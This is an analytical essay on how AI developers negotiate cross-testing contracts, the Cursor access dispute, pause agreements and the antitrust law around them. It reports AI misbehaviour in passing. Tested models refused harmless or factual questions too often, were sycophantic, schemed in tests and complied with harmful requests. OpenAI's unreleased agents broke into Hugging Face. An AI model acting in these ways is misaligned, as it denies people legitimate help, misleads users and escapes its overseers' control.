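The table applies each account to A and B after the deal's value fell to 85. Except where noted, the no-deal payoffs are 30 for A and 10 for B.

| Effect of the first talks | A's payoff | B's payoff | What outsiders might observe |
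|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 32.5 | Demands follow the new value of the deal |
| Refused offers of 55 and 35 become strict minimums | 30 | 10 | A developer rejects terms slightly below an old offer, although it has no better alternative |
| Both see a lapsed draft worth 70 and 30 as fair | 59.5 | 25.5 | Both start from the old draft and scale it down |
| A's concessions raised B's no-deal payoff to 20 | 47.5 | 37.5 | B uses what A disclosed, and A now concedes in smaller steps |
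| The breakdown lowered A's no-deal payoff to 20 | 47.5 | 37.5 | A softens after losing customers or public support |

The table has no row for learning because its effect depends on what each side believed before. A would offer more if it learned that it had underestimated B's costs, and B would ask for less if it learned that it had overestimated how badly A needed a deal. Both changes make the demands easier to reconcile, and they should come soon after a refusal, without any outside event to explain them.

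The final terms alone may not identify the cause. In the table, A gets 47.5 whether its concessions helped B or the breakdown hurt A. An observer would need to know what A disclosed during the first talks, and whether its position changed before or after the public reaction. Public demands are weaker evidence, because a developer may ask for more than it expects to get.

A sequence of talks can also make failure appear to lower later demands more than it does. Developers that learn from a failed round that no deal is possible have little reason to meet again, and those with strict minimums may not return either. Second rounds therefore tend to happen when at least one side has already decided to ask for less.

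## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated over testing each other's models?

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Early in 2026, according to a press report citing an unnamed source, they worked with their lawyers on a binding contract for further tests. No public account establishes whether they signed it. Later that year, a dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX over the coding tool Cursor also concerned what a competitor may do with a model's answers. It ended in a new agreement.

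### The 2025 tests

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which ran in June and early July 2025. Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two models that reason at length before they answer, o3 and o4-mini. For comparison, it ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) tested those two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models.

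Each company used the other's public API to test the versions of the models that were on sale. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside their own models, because the filters would have blocked many of the test prompts.

The two companies still didn't have the same access to each other's models. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, whereas OpenAI's report reproduces passages of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also used a text-only set-up built for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. A rival with expertise in testing may still know little about how to run another developer's model. Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons.

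Anthropic's main method was to have a version of Claude Opus 4 stage thousands of long conversations with each company's models. Claude then scored the transcripts, in nearly all cases without being told which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks or making drugs, when the test's instructions encouraged them to, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Claude or better on most of the tests, although it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

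Anthropic's own models also had problems. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed with or praised the user too readily. The most worrying form, in which a model endorses what look like delusions, was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Anthropic found no model from either company egregiously misaligned.

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at following a system's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy without web browsing, Claude refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming in the tests for it.

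The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of a serious misunderstanding, and each released its own report on 27 August 2025. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and could cite improvements on several weaknesses that Anthropic had found. Anthropic could likewise cite progress in Claude Opus 4.1. This timing made publication less damaging for both, because much of the criticism fell on models they had already improved on. It also meant that the findings came too late to affect the release of any tested model.

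Bowman and colleagues thank three people at OpenAI and one outsider, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for facilitating the exercise.

Afterwards, the companies differed over how much they wanted to repeat the tests. OpenAI called them straightforward to run and said that common tools would make the next round easier. Anthropic stressed the logistical effort and expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. It saw more promise in publishing its test materials for anyone to use. If those statements reflected what each company wanted, Anthropic had less to lose from not repeating the tests and so would have had the stronger bargaining position.

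### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

Earlier in August 2025, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from using its tools. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI's programmers allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from using Claude to improve competing products.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, whom Anthropic thanked for helping to arrange the tests, said the cut-off was unrelated to them. He is the only person who says so in TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said instead that he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. The order of events fits Zaremba's account, since the tests had finished in early July and the two companies still published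 together after the cut-off.

OpenAI's safety researchers and its product teams could both send prompts to Claude. If both groups depend on the same terms of service, the researchers can lose access because of something the product teams did. A separate contract for safety testing could prevent this by stating who may use the model, for what purpose, and what happens to the answers.

### The 2026 draft contract

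The Information first reported the negotiations in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published on 21 September 2026. Its source was one person with direct knowledge of the talks, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. According to a fuller summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the two companies and their lawyers were working early in 2026 to finalise an agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models. Both companies declined to comment.

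The reported terms resemble those of the 2025 exercise:

| | 2025 tests | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Released models | Released models |
| Access | Public API | API |
| Safety filters | Both sides relaxed some | Not reported |
| The other side's data | No rule stated | Neither side keeps it |
| Legal form | Not stated | Binding contract |
| Publication | Exchange of results, then two reports on the same day | Not reported |

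On this evidence, the draft contract formalized an existing practice more than it extended it. The draft left out unreleased models. Its clearest addition was the ban on keeping data (fourth row), which would limit a tester's ability to train its own models on a rival's answers. Both companies were concerned about this kind of copying at the time. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that they and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models' outputs.

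How the talks ended is much less clear. SBS's summary leaves open whether the companies concluded the agreement before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mint wrote that the two companies "are negotiating", and so did Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. The headline of Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* also describes the talks as ongoing, but the article dates them to earlier in the year. All three relayed The Information's reporting, so they are not independent evidence that the talks continued into September.

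The claim that the companies abandoned the deal has even weaker support. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, took it from a podcast, *The AI Daily Brief*, which summarised the reporting as a deal "abandoned for unknown reasons". That summary may be an inference from the word "neared" in The Information's headline. The best-supported account is that the talks took place early in 2026 and got as far as finalising a text. Later coverage does not appear to have settled whether the companies signed it, dropped it or left it unfinished.

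Ehsan nevertheless gives reasons why such a deal would fail. A developer that lets a rival test its model reveals the model's weaknesses to that rival. This hurts the developer immediately, while the safety benefit is spread widely. A written warning from a rival also creates a legal risk. Elon Musk, who has proposed that rival developers review each other's models before release, said that a company that released its model despite such a warning would face enormous liability.

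These arguments fit pre-release testing better than the draft. Under the reported terms, the model would already be on sale when the warning arrived, and the tester would use much the same interface as a paying customer. A warning could still cause legal trouble if the developer kept selling the model unchanged, and a tester could still break its promise about data. Amodei also worried that cooperation between leading developers might break competition law. Any of these three concerns could have ended the talks, but there is no evidence that one did.

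### OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor

On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor. Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI, so the purchase made a direct competitor OpenAI's customer. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. It said Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

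Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia note that OpenAI's contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so OpenAI had a reason to act quickly. Giving notice preserved its right to leave, and choosing the longest notice period allowed about eleven weeks for talks. The announcement may therefore have been partly a bargaining move, even if OpenAI's distrust was real.

Neither side's public statements suggested much interest in compromise. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes the OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the decision "boils down to trust". Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was more conciliatory, saying that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic and that his company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the dispute.

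The deadline passed without a cut-off because OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access. The companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, by which time SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes the deal as a reversal of the August decision. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the deal more tightly restricts how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and OpenAI also improved its safeguards. In return for accepting tighter rules, Grok Build kept its existing access and gained OpenAI's more capable Astra models. Neither company disclosed the price.

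### What each side had without a deal

None of these companies has published what it expected to get if the talks failed, so any answer is inference from their circumstances.

OpenAI and Anthropic could both manage without a cross-testing contract. Each had its own safety tests and could invite outside evaluators. Anthropic was also publishing some of its test materials, which OpenAI could run on its own models without showing Anthropic the results. A contract would have added a rival's judgement and unpublished tests. Those may be valuable, but the companies had less to gain from a contract than they would have if the alternative were no testing at all.

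Legal and staff costs can exceed the gain from a contract when that gain is small. Suppose the contract would have raised the two companies' combined payoff from 90 to 100, in invented units, so that each could gain 5. If lawyers and staff cost each company 6, both would be better off dropping the contract, even if they trusted each other and agreed on every clause. Talks like these can end because people move on to more urgent work, so there is no refusal for journalists to report.

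SBS describes a four-day intrusion into Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI agents, after which OpenAI began to review its whole safety strategy. Carrying on with few outside checks had probably become a worse option for OpenAI, so Anthropic could have asked for more. But the attack also made the draft less useful to both companies. The draft covered only released models, so even full compliance would not have given Anthropic's testers access to those agents.

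SpaceX and OpenAI had more to lose from a breakdown, because it would have ended a service people were already using. Truell's figure of 5 per cent suggests the loss to Cursor would have been modest, although he had an obvious reason to play it down. Programmers could also get around a cut-off by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or installing OpenAI's coding extension. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* points out that a user's own account would not work with autocomplete, background agents and several other features.

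The same workarounds limited OpenAI's losses, since some of Cursor's users would have kept paying OpenAI directly. Cursor's position was also likely to worsen with time, because OpenAI had said it would not supply future models under the old contract, and each new release would have left Cursor's customers further behind. This may have helped OpenAI get stricter terms. But OpenAI let its own deadline pass, which suggests that it either valued the business or thought a deal was close.

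A breakdown over Cursor would also have been a visible loss from the status quo on a known date, and loss-averse companies work harder to avoid such losses. If the testing contract lapsed, each company carried on as before. That difference could help explain why the Cursor dispute ended in a deal within about three months, but money could explain it too. OpenAI was selling a product to SpaceX, whereas the reported terms of the testing contract include no payment.

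### Did their demands rise or fall?

In September 2026, OpenAI offered outsiders more access than the draft would have given Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-like access. Mint also reports that he supported an industry standards body and a formal process for reporting serious incidents to the government. Taken alone, this suggests that OpenAI was demanding less protection from scrutiny.

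But that access would go to independent evaluators, who don't sell competing models, so it is little evidence of what OpenAI would now let Anthropic see. When Musk proposed in September that rivals test each other's models before release, Altman continued to back independent evaluators instead. OpenAI also wanted to keep some control over releases. That month it called for international technical standards on automated AI research, safeguards and incident reporting, but said these should not automatically become licensing rules or compulsory approval before release, as Rai reports.

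Anthropic's position became more ambitious but, in one respect, more conditional. In 2025 it expected joint exercises to play a minor role. By September 2026 it was offering evaluators employee-like access and asking the whole industry to coordinate on the pace of development. Amodei wrote that coordination on pace would need a waiver from competition law, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

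These changes can't show whether a failed deal raises or lowers the next demands, because nobody outside the talks knows what each side asked for, or even whether the talks failed. The attack on Hugging Face and the public argument over slowing down also came between the talks and the changes, and either could have changed the companies' positions regardless of the draft contract. The evidence does count against the simple prediction that both companies would return to the old terms and refuse to go beyond them, since both offered deeper access, although to someone else.

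In the Cursor dispute, at least, both sides' earlier positions are public. OpenAI moved from ending the contract in August to supplying its best models, but it obtained stricter rules on outputs than those in the old contract. SpaceX accepted those rules after Musk had professed indifference, and it gained access to Astra. Without knowing the price, outsiders can't tell which company conceded more.

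## Will a developer pause only if its rivals do?

When a developer pauses, its competitors share the benefit, because a disaster anywhere in the industry would hurt them too. They benefit even if they don't pause themselves, which economists call *free-riding*. Testing a rival's model creates less of this problem, because the developer that does it keeps most of what it learns. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down. By then, Anthropic had given up most of its earlier promise to stop on its own if necessary.

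### Free-riding among five developers

Suppose five similar developers are each deciding whether to pause for a year. A developer that pauses loses revenue and research worth 4. Its pause also makes the industry safer, which is worth 1.5 to each of the five, including the one that pauses.

| Other developers that pause | Payoff if this one pauses | Payoff if it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
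| 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 |

In every row, the developer does 2.5 better by carrying on, because it saves 4 and loses only 1.5, its own share of the benefit. All five therefore carry on and gain nothing, although each would gain 3.5 if they all paused.

A conditional commitment, which binds a developer only if named others also commit, can remove the reason to stay out. Suppose the five developers are offered a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. If one refuses, the other four are not bound to pause, so it gets nothing instead of the 6 it would have gotten from their pause. If all five sign, it gets 3.5. A developer that signs also loses nothing if another refuses.

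But the contract gives every developer a veto. If pausing costs one developer 8 instead of 4, it would lose 0.5 even if all five paused, so it refuses and nobody pauses. The others could pay it to join, but then each of them would have a reason to claim that its own cost is 8. The other four might also be tempted to pause without it, since each would still gain 2. A developer that expects this can refuse to join and gain 6 from their pause. The contract therefore works only if the other four would really abandon the pause if one refused.

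A lower threshold removes the veto. Suppose the contract binds its signers once three developers have signed. If exactly three sign, each of them gains 0.5 and the two outsiders gain 4.5 each. A member that left would end the pause and lose its 0.5, and an outsider that joined would see its gain fall from 4.5 to 2, so no developer benefits from switching. If all five had signed, one could leave and raise its gain from 3.5 to 6, and a second could then leave and raise its gain from 2 to 4.5. The pause would shrink to three members, and the total gain would fall from 17.5 to 10.5.

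Each developer would also prefer to be one of the two outsiders. If they all had to decide at the same time, one equilibrium would have each developer sign with a probability of about 22 per cent, and three or more would then sign only 7 per cent of the time. In practice the developers would talk first, but they could end up in a standoff over who gets to stay out.

The economist Scott Barrett studied such agreements in 1994, using environmental treaties, which no government can force another to join. He called an agreement *self-enforcing* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that these agreements attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from cooperation. Changing the cost of pausing has the same effect in the example:

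| Cost of pausing | Each developer's gain if all five pause | Members of a self-enforcing pause | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 60% |
| 5.5 | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 5 | 100% |

A developer stays in the pause only if its departure would make pausing pointless for the rest. When a developer loses little by pausing (top row), two have reason to pause even if nobody joins them, so the other three can stay out without ending the pause. When a developer loses a lot, pausing is worthwhile only if all five take part.

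The example probably makes pauses by small groups look better than they would be, because developers that pause are likely to lose more when more rivals carry on and win customers. If each rival that carried on took a further 1 from every developer that paused, three developers pausing together would lose 1.5 each, while four would gain 1 each and five would still gain 3.5 each. A pause by the three leading companies could then fail even if they trusted one another completely.

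These calculations also assume that developers keep their promises. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between two developers that may not. A developer can skip safety work to move faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If skipping the work doubles its speed, the two developers' interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between 50 and 83 per cent. Both would then do better if both were careful, but developers that copy whoever is most successful end up careless. (The percentages come from the model's formulas and are not estimates of real risk.)

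Some developers in the model promise to be careful but keep the promise only if their rival makes it too. Others make the promise intending to break it. Han and colleagues concluded that voluntary promises need a penalty for breaking them, which either the rival or an outside institution could impose. In the model, the penalty slows the offender, and a rival that imposes it also slows itself. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty, which leaves it free to take risks when the likely benefits justify them.

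### What the companies have promised

In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for preventing catastrophes, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The pause clause in version 2.2, from May 2025, did not depend on rivals. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk.

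Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, made the main pause commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

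The new policy requires Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are demonstrably careful. Both conditions apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 means roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If a competitor merely adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

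OpenAI made a different kind of conditional promise in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. It may lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is. The summary in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* covers only a rival's release of such a system. Google DeepMind took a similar but more general position in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

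The exact wording matters, because it determines what evidence a developer needs before it acts:

| Promise | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model in training has capabilities "comparable or greater" than one that requires stronger security | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, when it leads | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
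| Anthropic, version 3.0, when rivals are careful | "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models can make strong arguments "that catastrophic risk is contained" | Delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "If we are able to rigorously confirm" that a rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |

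Version 3.0 changed what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under version 2.2, it had to pause unless it could show that a rival was being reckless. Under version 3.0, it may carry on unless it has good evidence that it leads or that its rivals are careful. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell. It also doesn't have to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, when it would lose most by stopping.

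Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads also requires it only to use up its lead for the sake of safety, not to fall behind. If Anthropic were six months ahead and stopped while its rivals continued at full speed, its duty to delay would end within six months, once it no longer believed its lead was significant.

Anthropic's promise about careful rivals resembles the contract that needs all five signatures, because one careless competitor would release Anthropic from it. If every developer made the same promise, each could end up waiting for strong evidence that the others were careful, and none would have to act first. OpenAI's clause avoids this because OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and lowers them only after a rival's misconduct. But several developers could each decide that relaxing their own safeguards adds little to the total risk, and the combined increase could still be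 large.

Anthropic later softened the change. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps the same triggers but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases. This wording leaves the decision to Anthropic, so a rival deciding whether to pause can't rely on it.

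The July edition also redefined "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research appears to have doubled the rate of progress. The policy compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress before that help. A steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier resembles the doubling threshold, but doesn't show that it was met, because the finding uses neither of the policy's baselines.

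### Calls for a shared pause in 2026

Anthropic went further in June with *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that might soon design their own successors. The company reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. Scientific American quotes the essay's conclusion that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

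Anthropic wrote that, if there were a way to verify compliance, it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other frontier developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists Anthropic's conditions. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compared this arrangement to an extremely complex form of arms control.

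Anthropic's stated expectation is not binding, and it requires nothing of the company until someone builds a way to verify a pause. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, then valued at almost 1 trillion dollars, was preparing to sell shares to the public. A promise to stop alone could have worried investors far more than a promise to stop if everyone else did. Still, rivals could hold Anthropic to its statement if they ever offer a verifiable pause.

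The employees' petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing development, also assumed that no developer would stop alone. Axios reported that its signatories, who included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, cited "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition is weaker evidence of a conflict between staff and management than the number of signatures suggests. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had gone further and called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. According to Felstead, its appeal collected tens of thousands of signatures but did not get any developer to pause.

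OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. It announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. According to Axios, Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents had forced the company to pause training. This is consistent with the free-riding example, because the immediate danger came from OpenAI's own systems, and another attack would have hurt OpenAI most. If a pause is worth 5 to the developer itself instead of 1.5, the developer gains overall even if it loses 4 by pausing. Developers may therefore pause alone to fix their own problems but still refuse to do so to slow the industry.

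In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies take the cheapest steps alone and the expensive ones together. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but a limit on the pace of progress would need coordination among companies and with governments. He also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, as reported by Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*:

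1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of models before release, possibly under a global standards body
3. a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of development, or even a pause.

Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage but might improve safety a great deal. If he is right, a moderate slowdown is easier to sustain than a full pause. Suppose slowing down takes 1 from a developer's payoff and adds 0.9 to the payoff of each of the five. If all five slow down, each gains 3.5, the same as from the full pause, but staying out now improves a developer's payoff by only 0.1 instead of 2.5. A small penalty would then keep everyone in. This result depends on his claim that the first part of a slowdown brings most of the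 safety. If half a pause halved both the loss and the benefit, the gain from cooperating would halve along with the temptation to stay out.

Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all supported Amodei's call, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, but they may not have supported the same thing. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that this would be worth the tradeoff, Huamani and Chan report. He added that American competitive pressure could never justify recklessness. Musk expected research itself to continue at much the same pace. In the reported replies, nobody commits to a date, a trigger or a measure of speed, so each chief executive could claim to be pacing development whatever his company did.

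### Objections to slowing down together

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown because he thought it would let China get ahead. Infocom reports that his AI adviser, David Sacks, agreed and considers fears of an existential threat from AI exaggerated. The concern about China applies most to a pause by American companies alone. If a Chinese developer carried on and took 3 from each of the four that paused, each of the four would lose 1 overall. A contract that takes effect only when every leading developer has signed would avoid this loss, as long as the developers could detect cheating, because the four would carry on until the Chinese developer had also signed.

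Amodei's plan includes talks with China, and he compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. But if everyone must sign, China or any other participant can block the pause. Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that the coordination required was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments instead hold companies accountable for the risks of their technology, or limit the companies' access to electricity and water. These measures wouldn't depend on developers' promises to one another, but a country that imposed them alone would have the same worry about foreign rivals.

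Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in objection that a handful of powerful companies from one country would decide the standards and the speed limit for a technology that affects everyone. According to Infocom, he also suspected that the leading developers' calls for safety could help them keep their lead. He opposed the exemption from competition law that Amodei wanted for such an agreement.

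In the five-developer example, a company that stays outside the pause gains more than those that join it. Cohere should therefore welcome a genuine pause by its larger competitors, provided it remains free to catch up. Gomez's objection makes more sense if he expects the leaders' terms to bind Cohere too, for instance because governments make them law or customers demand them. The leaders would have good reason to seek this, because it is the obvious way to stop outsiders from free-riding. Measures that make a shared pause stable can also protect the companies that designed it from competition, so a regulator would have to judge whether a given rule does more for safety or for the leaders.

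### Does pausing alone weaken a developer's position?

A developer that will pause whatever its rivals do has little left to offer them in a deal. Suppose one of the five has promised to do this, and the developers can pay one another as part of a deal. Without a deal, the other four get 1.5 each and the one that pauses loses 2.5. A deal in which all five pause is worth 17.5 in total, which is 14 more than they get without one. If they share this surplus equally, as in Nash's solution, the four get 4.3 each and the one that made the promise gets only 0.3. If it had not made the promise, each of the five would have received 3.5.

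On this view, version 3.0 improved Anthropic's bargaining position because rivals had to offer something in return for a pause. But Anthropic also showed that it would rewrite a promise that had become inconvenient. One commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the old text clearly read as unconditional. A rival that agrees has reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep a new promise, and may ask for stricter verification or a penalty before it signs.

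A pause can also weaken a developer's bargaining position if it lasts while the talks continue. Suppose that in the two-developer example A stops training and B attracts some of its customers, so A's no-deal payoff falls from 30 to 20 and B's rises from 10 to 15. If a deal is still worth 100, Nash's formula gives A 52.5 instead of 60. Felstead notes that in June Anthropic made a similar point about the whole industry, writing that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion it wanted.

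On the other hand, a pause can give rivals information that a statement can't. If B believes that A is desperate to keep its release date, B will hold out for better terms. A could show that it is more patient than B thought by stopping for a month at its own expense. The pause would also let outsiders test ways of verifying that a developer has stopped. OpenAI's two-week pause is a weak signal of patience, since it followed an accident and OpenAI had urgent reasons of its own to stop. Rivals could even cite it as evidence that a short pause costs OpenAI less than the company claims.

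Unilateral steps that require little sacrifice have already had some success. For example, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's access for outside evaluators. But OpenAI could do this without slowing its research, and it was under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face, so its promise is weak evidence of whether a rival would match a pause.

Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Without a sale date to meet, OpenAI has less to fear from long negotiations. Anthropic's plans for its own share sale could make it less patient than OpenAI, unless investors see a safety agreement as a reason to buy.

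A developer could limit the risk of going first by pausing for a fixed period and extending the pause only if the others join. If the payoffs in the five-developer example are yearly amounts, pausing alone for a month lowers the developer's payoff by about 0.2. A year-long pause by all five is worth 3.5 to each, so the month alone is worthwhile if it makes that outcome at least 6 percentage points more likely. This assumes that the developer can restart without further loss. If a month is enough for a rival to win over the developer's largest customers or best researchers, the loss could be several times larger.

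## Is it lawful for rivals to agree on testing or a pause?

A contract that stops training only once every leading developer has signed would remove much of the reason to free-ride. But it would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, which American courts treat more harshly than almost any other kind of agreement. Shared safety testing is easier to defend because each company still decides for itself what to build and sell. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of agreement between AI developers, so lawyers must argue from older cases in other industries.

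### Why a pause is riskier than a test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal *per se*, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

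Antitrust law normally treats an agreement to produce less like price-fixing, because scarcity also raises prices. In March 2026, Felstead argued in the online publication Lawfare that courts could readily see a joint pause as this kind of limit on output. In a second article that June, after Anthropic called for a verifiable pause, Felstead cited *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits as illegal per se. The case also gives developers a little hope, because the Court weighed the merits of the college sports association's limits on televised football instead of condemning them automatically. It did so because leagues can't exist without some rules agreed among rivals, though it still struck the limits down.

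Two companies that test each other's models aren't agreeing to sell less, and the tests may improve both products. Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to encourage joint research. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and a company that loses can limit the damages to the actual harm rather than triple that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output.

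Testing a rival's unreleased model carries more legal risk than testing a released one, because the tester could time its own releases using what it learns about the rival's next product and launch date. Felstead suggests that fear of scrutiny may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, though neither company has confirmed it. A contract could reduce the risk by barring the companies from exchanging launch dates or sharing test results with their product teams. But if the companies also promised to hold back any model that failed, their testing agreement would become a pause agreement.

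A promise that looks unilateral can raise the same problem. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist another company without that company's consent. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an agreement to restrict output.

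### How the design changes the risk

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed several versions of a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The first three rows below draw on Felstead's assessment of these versions, and the last row covers a law that would require developers to stop.

| Arrangement | What commits a developer | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Nothing | Low, because there is no agreement |
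| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Its contract with the auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers sign a pause agreement | Its contract with its rivals | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| A law requires developers to stop at a set threshold | The law | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

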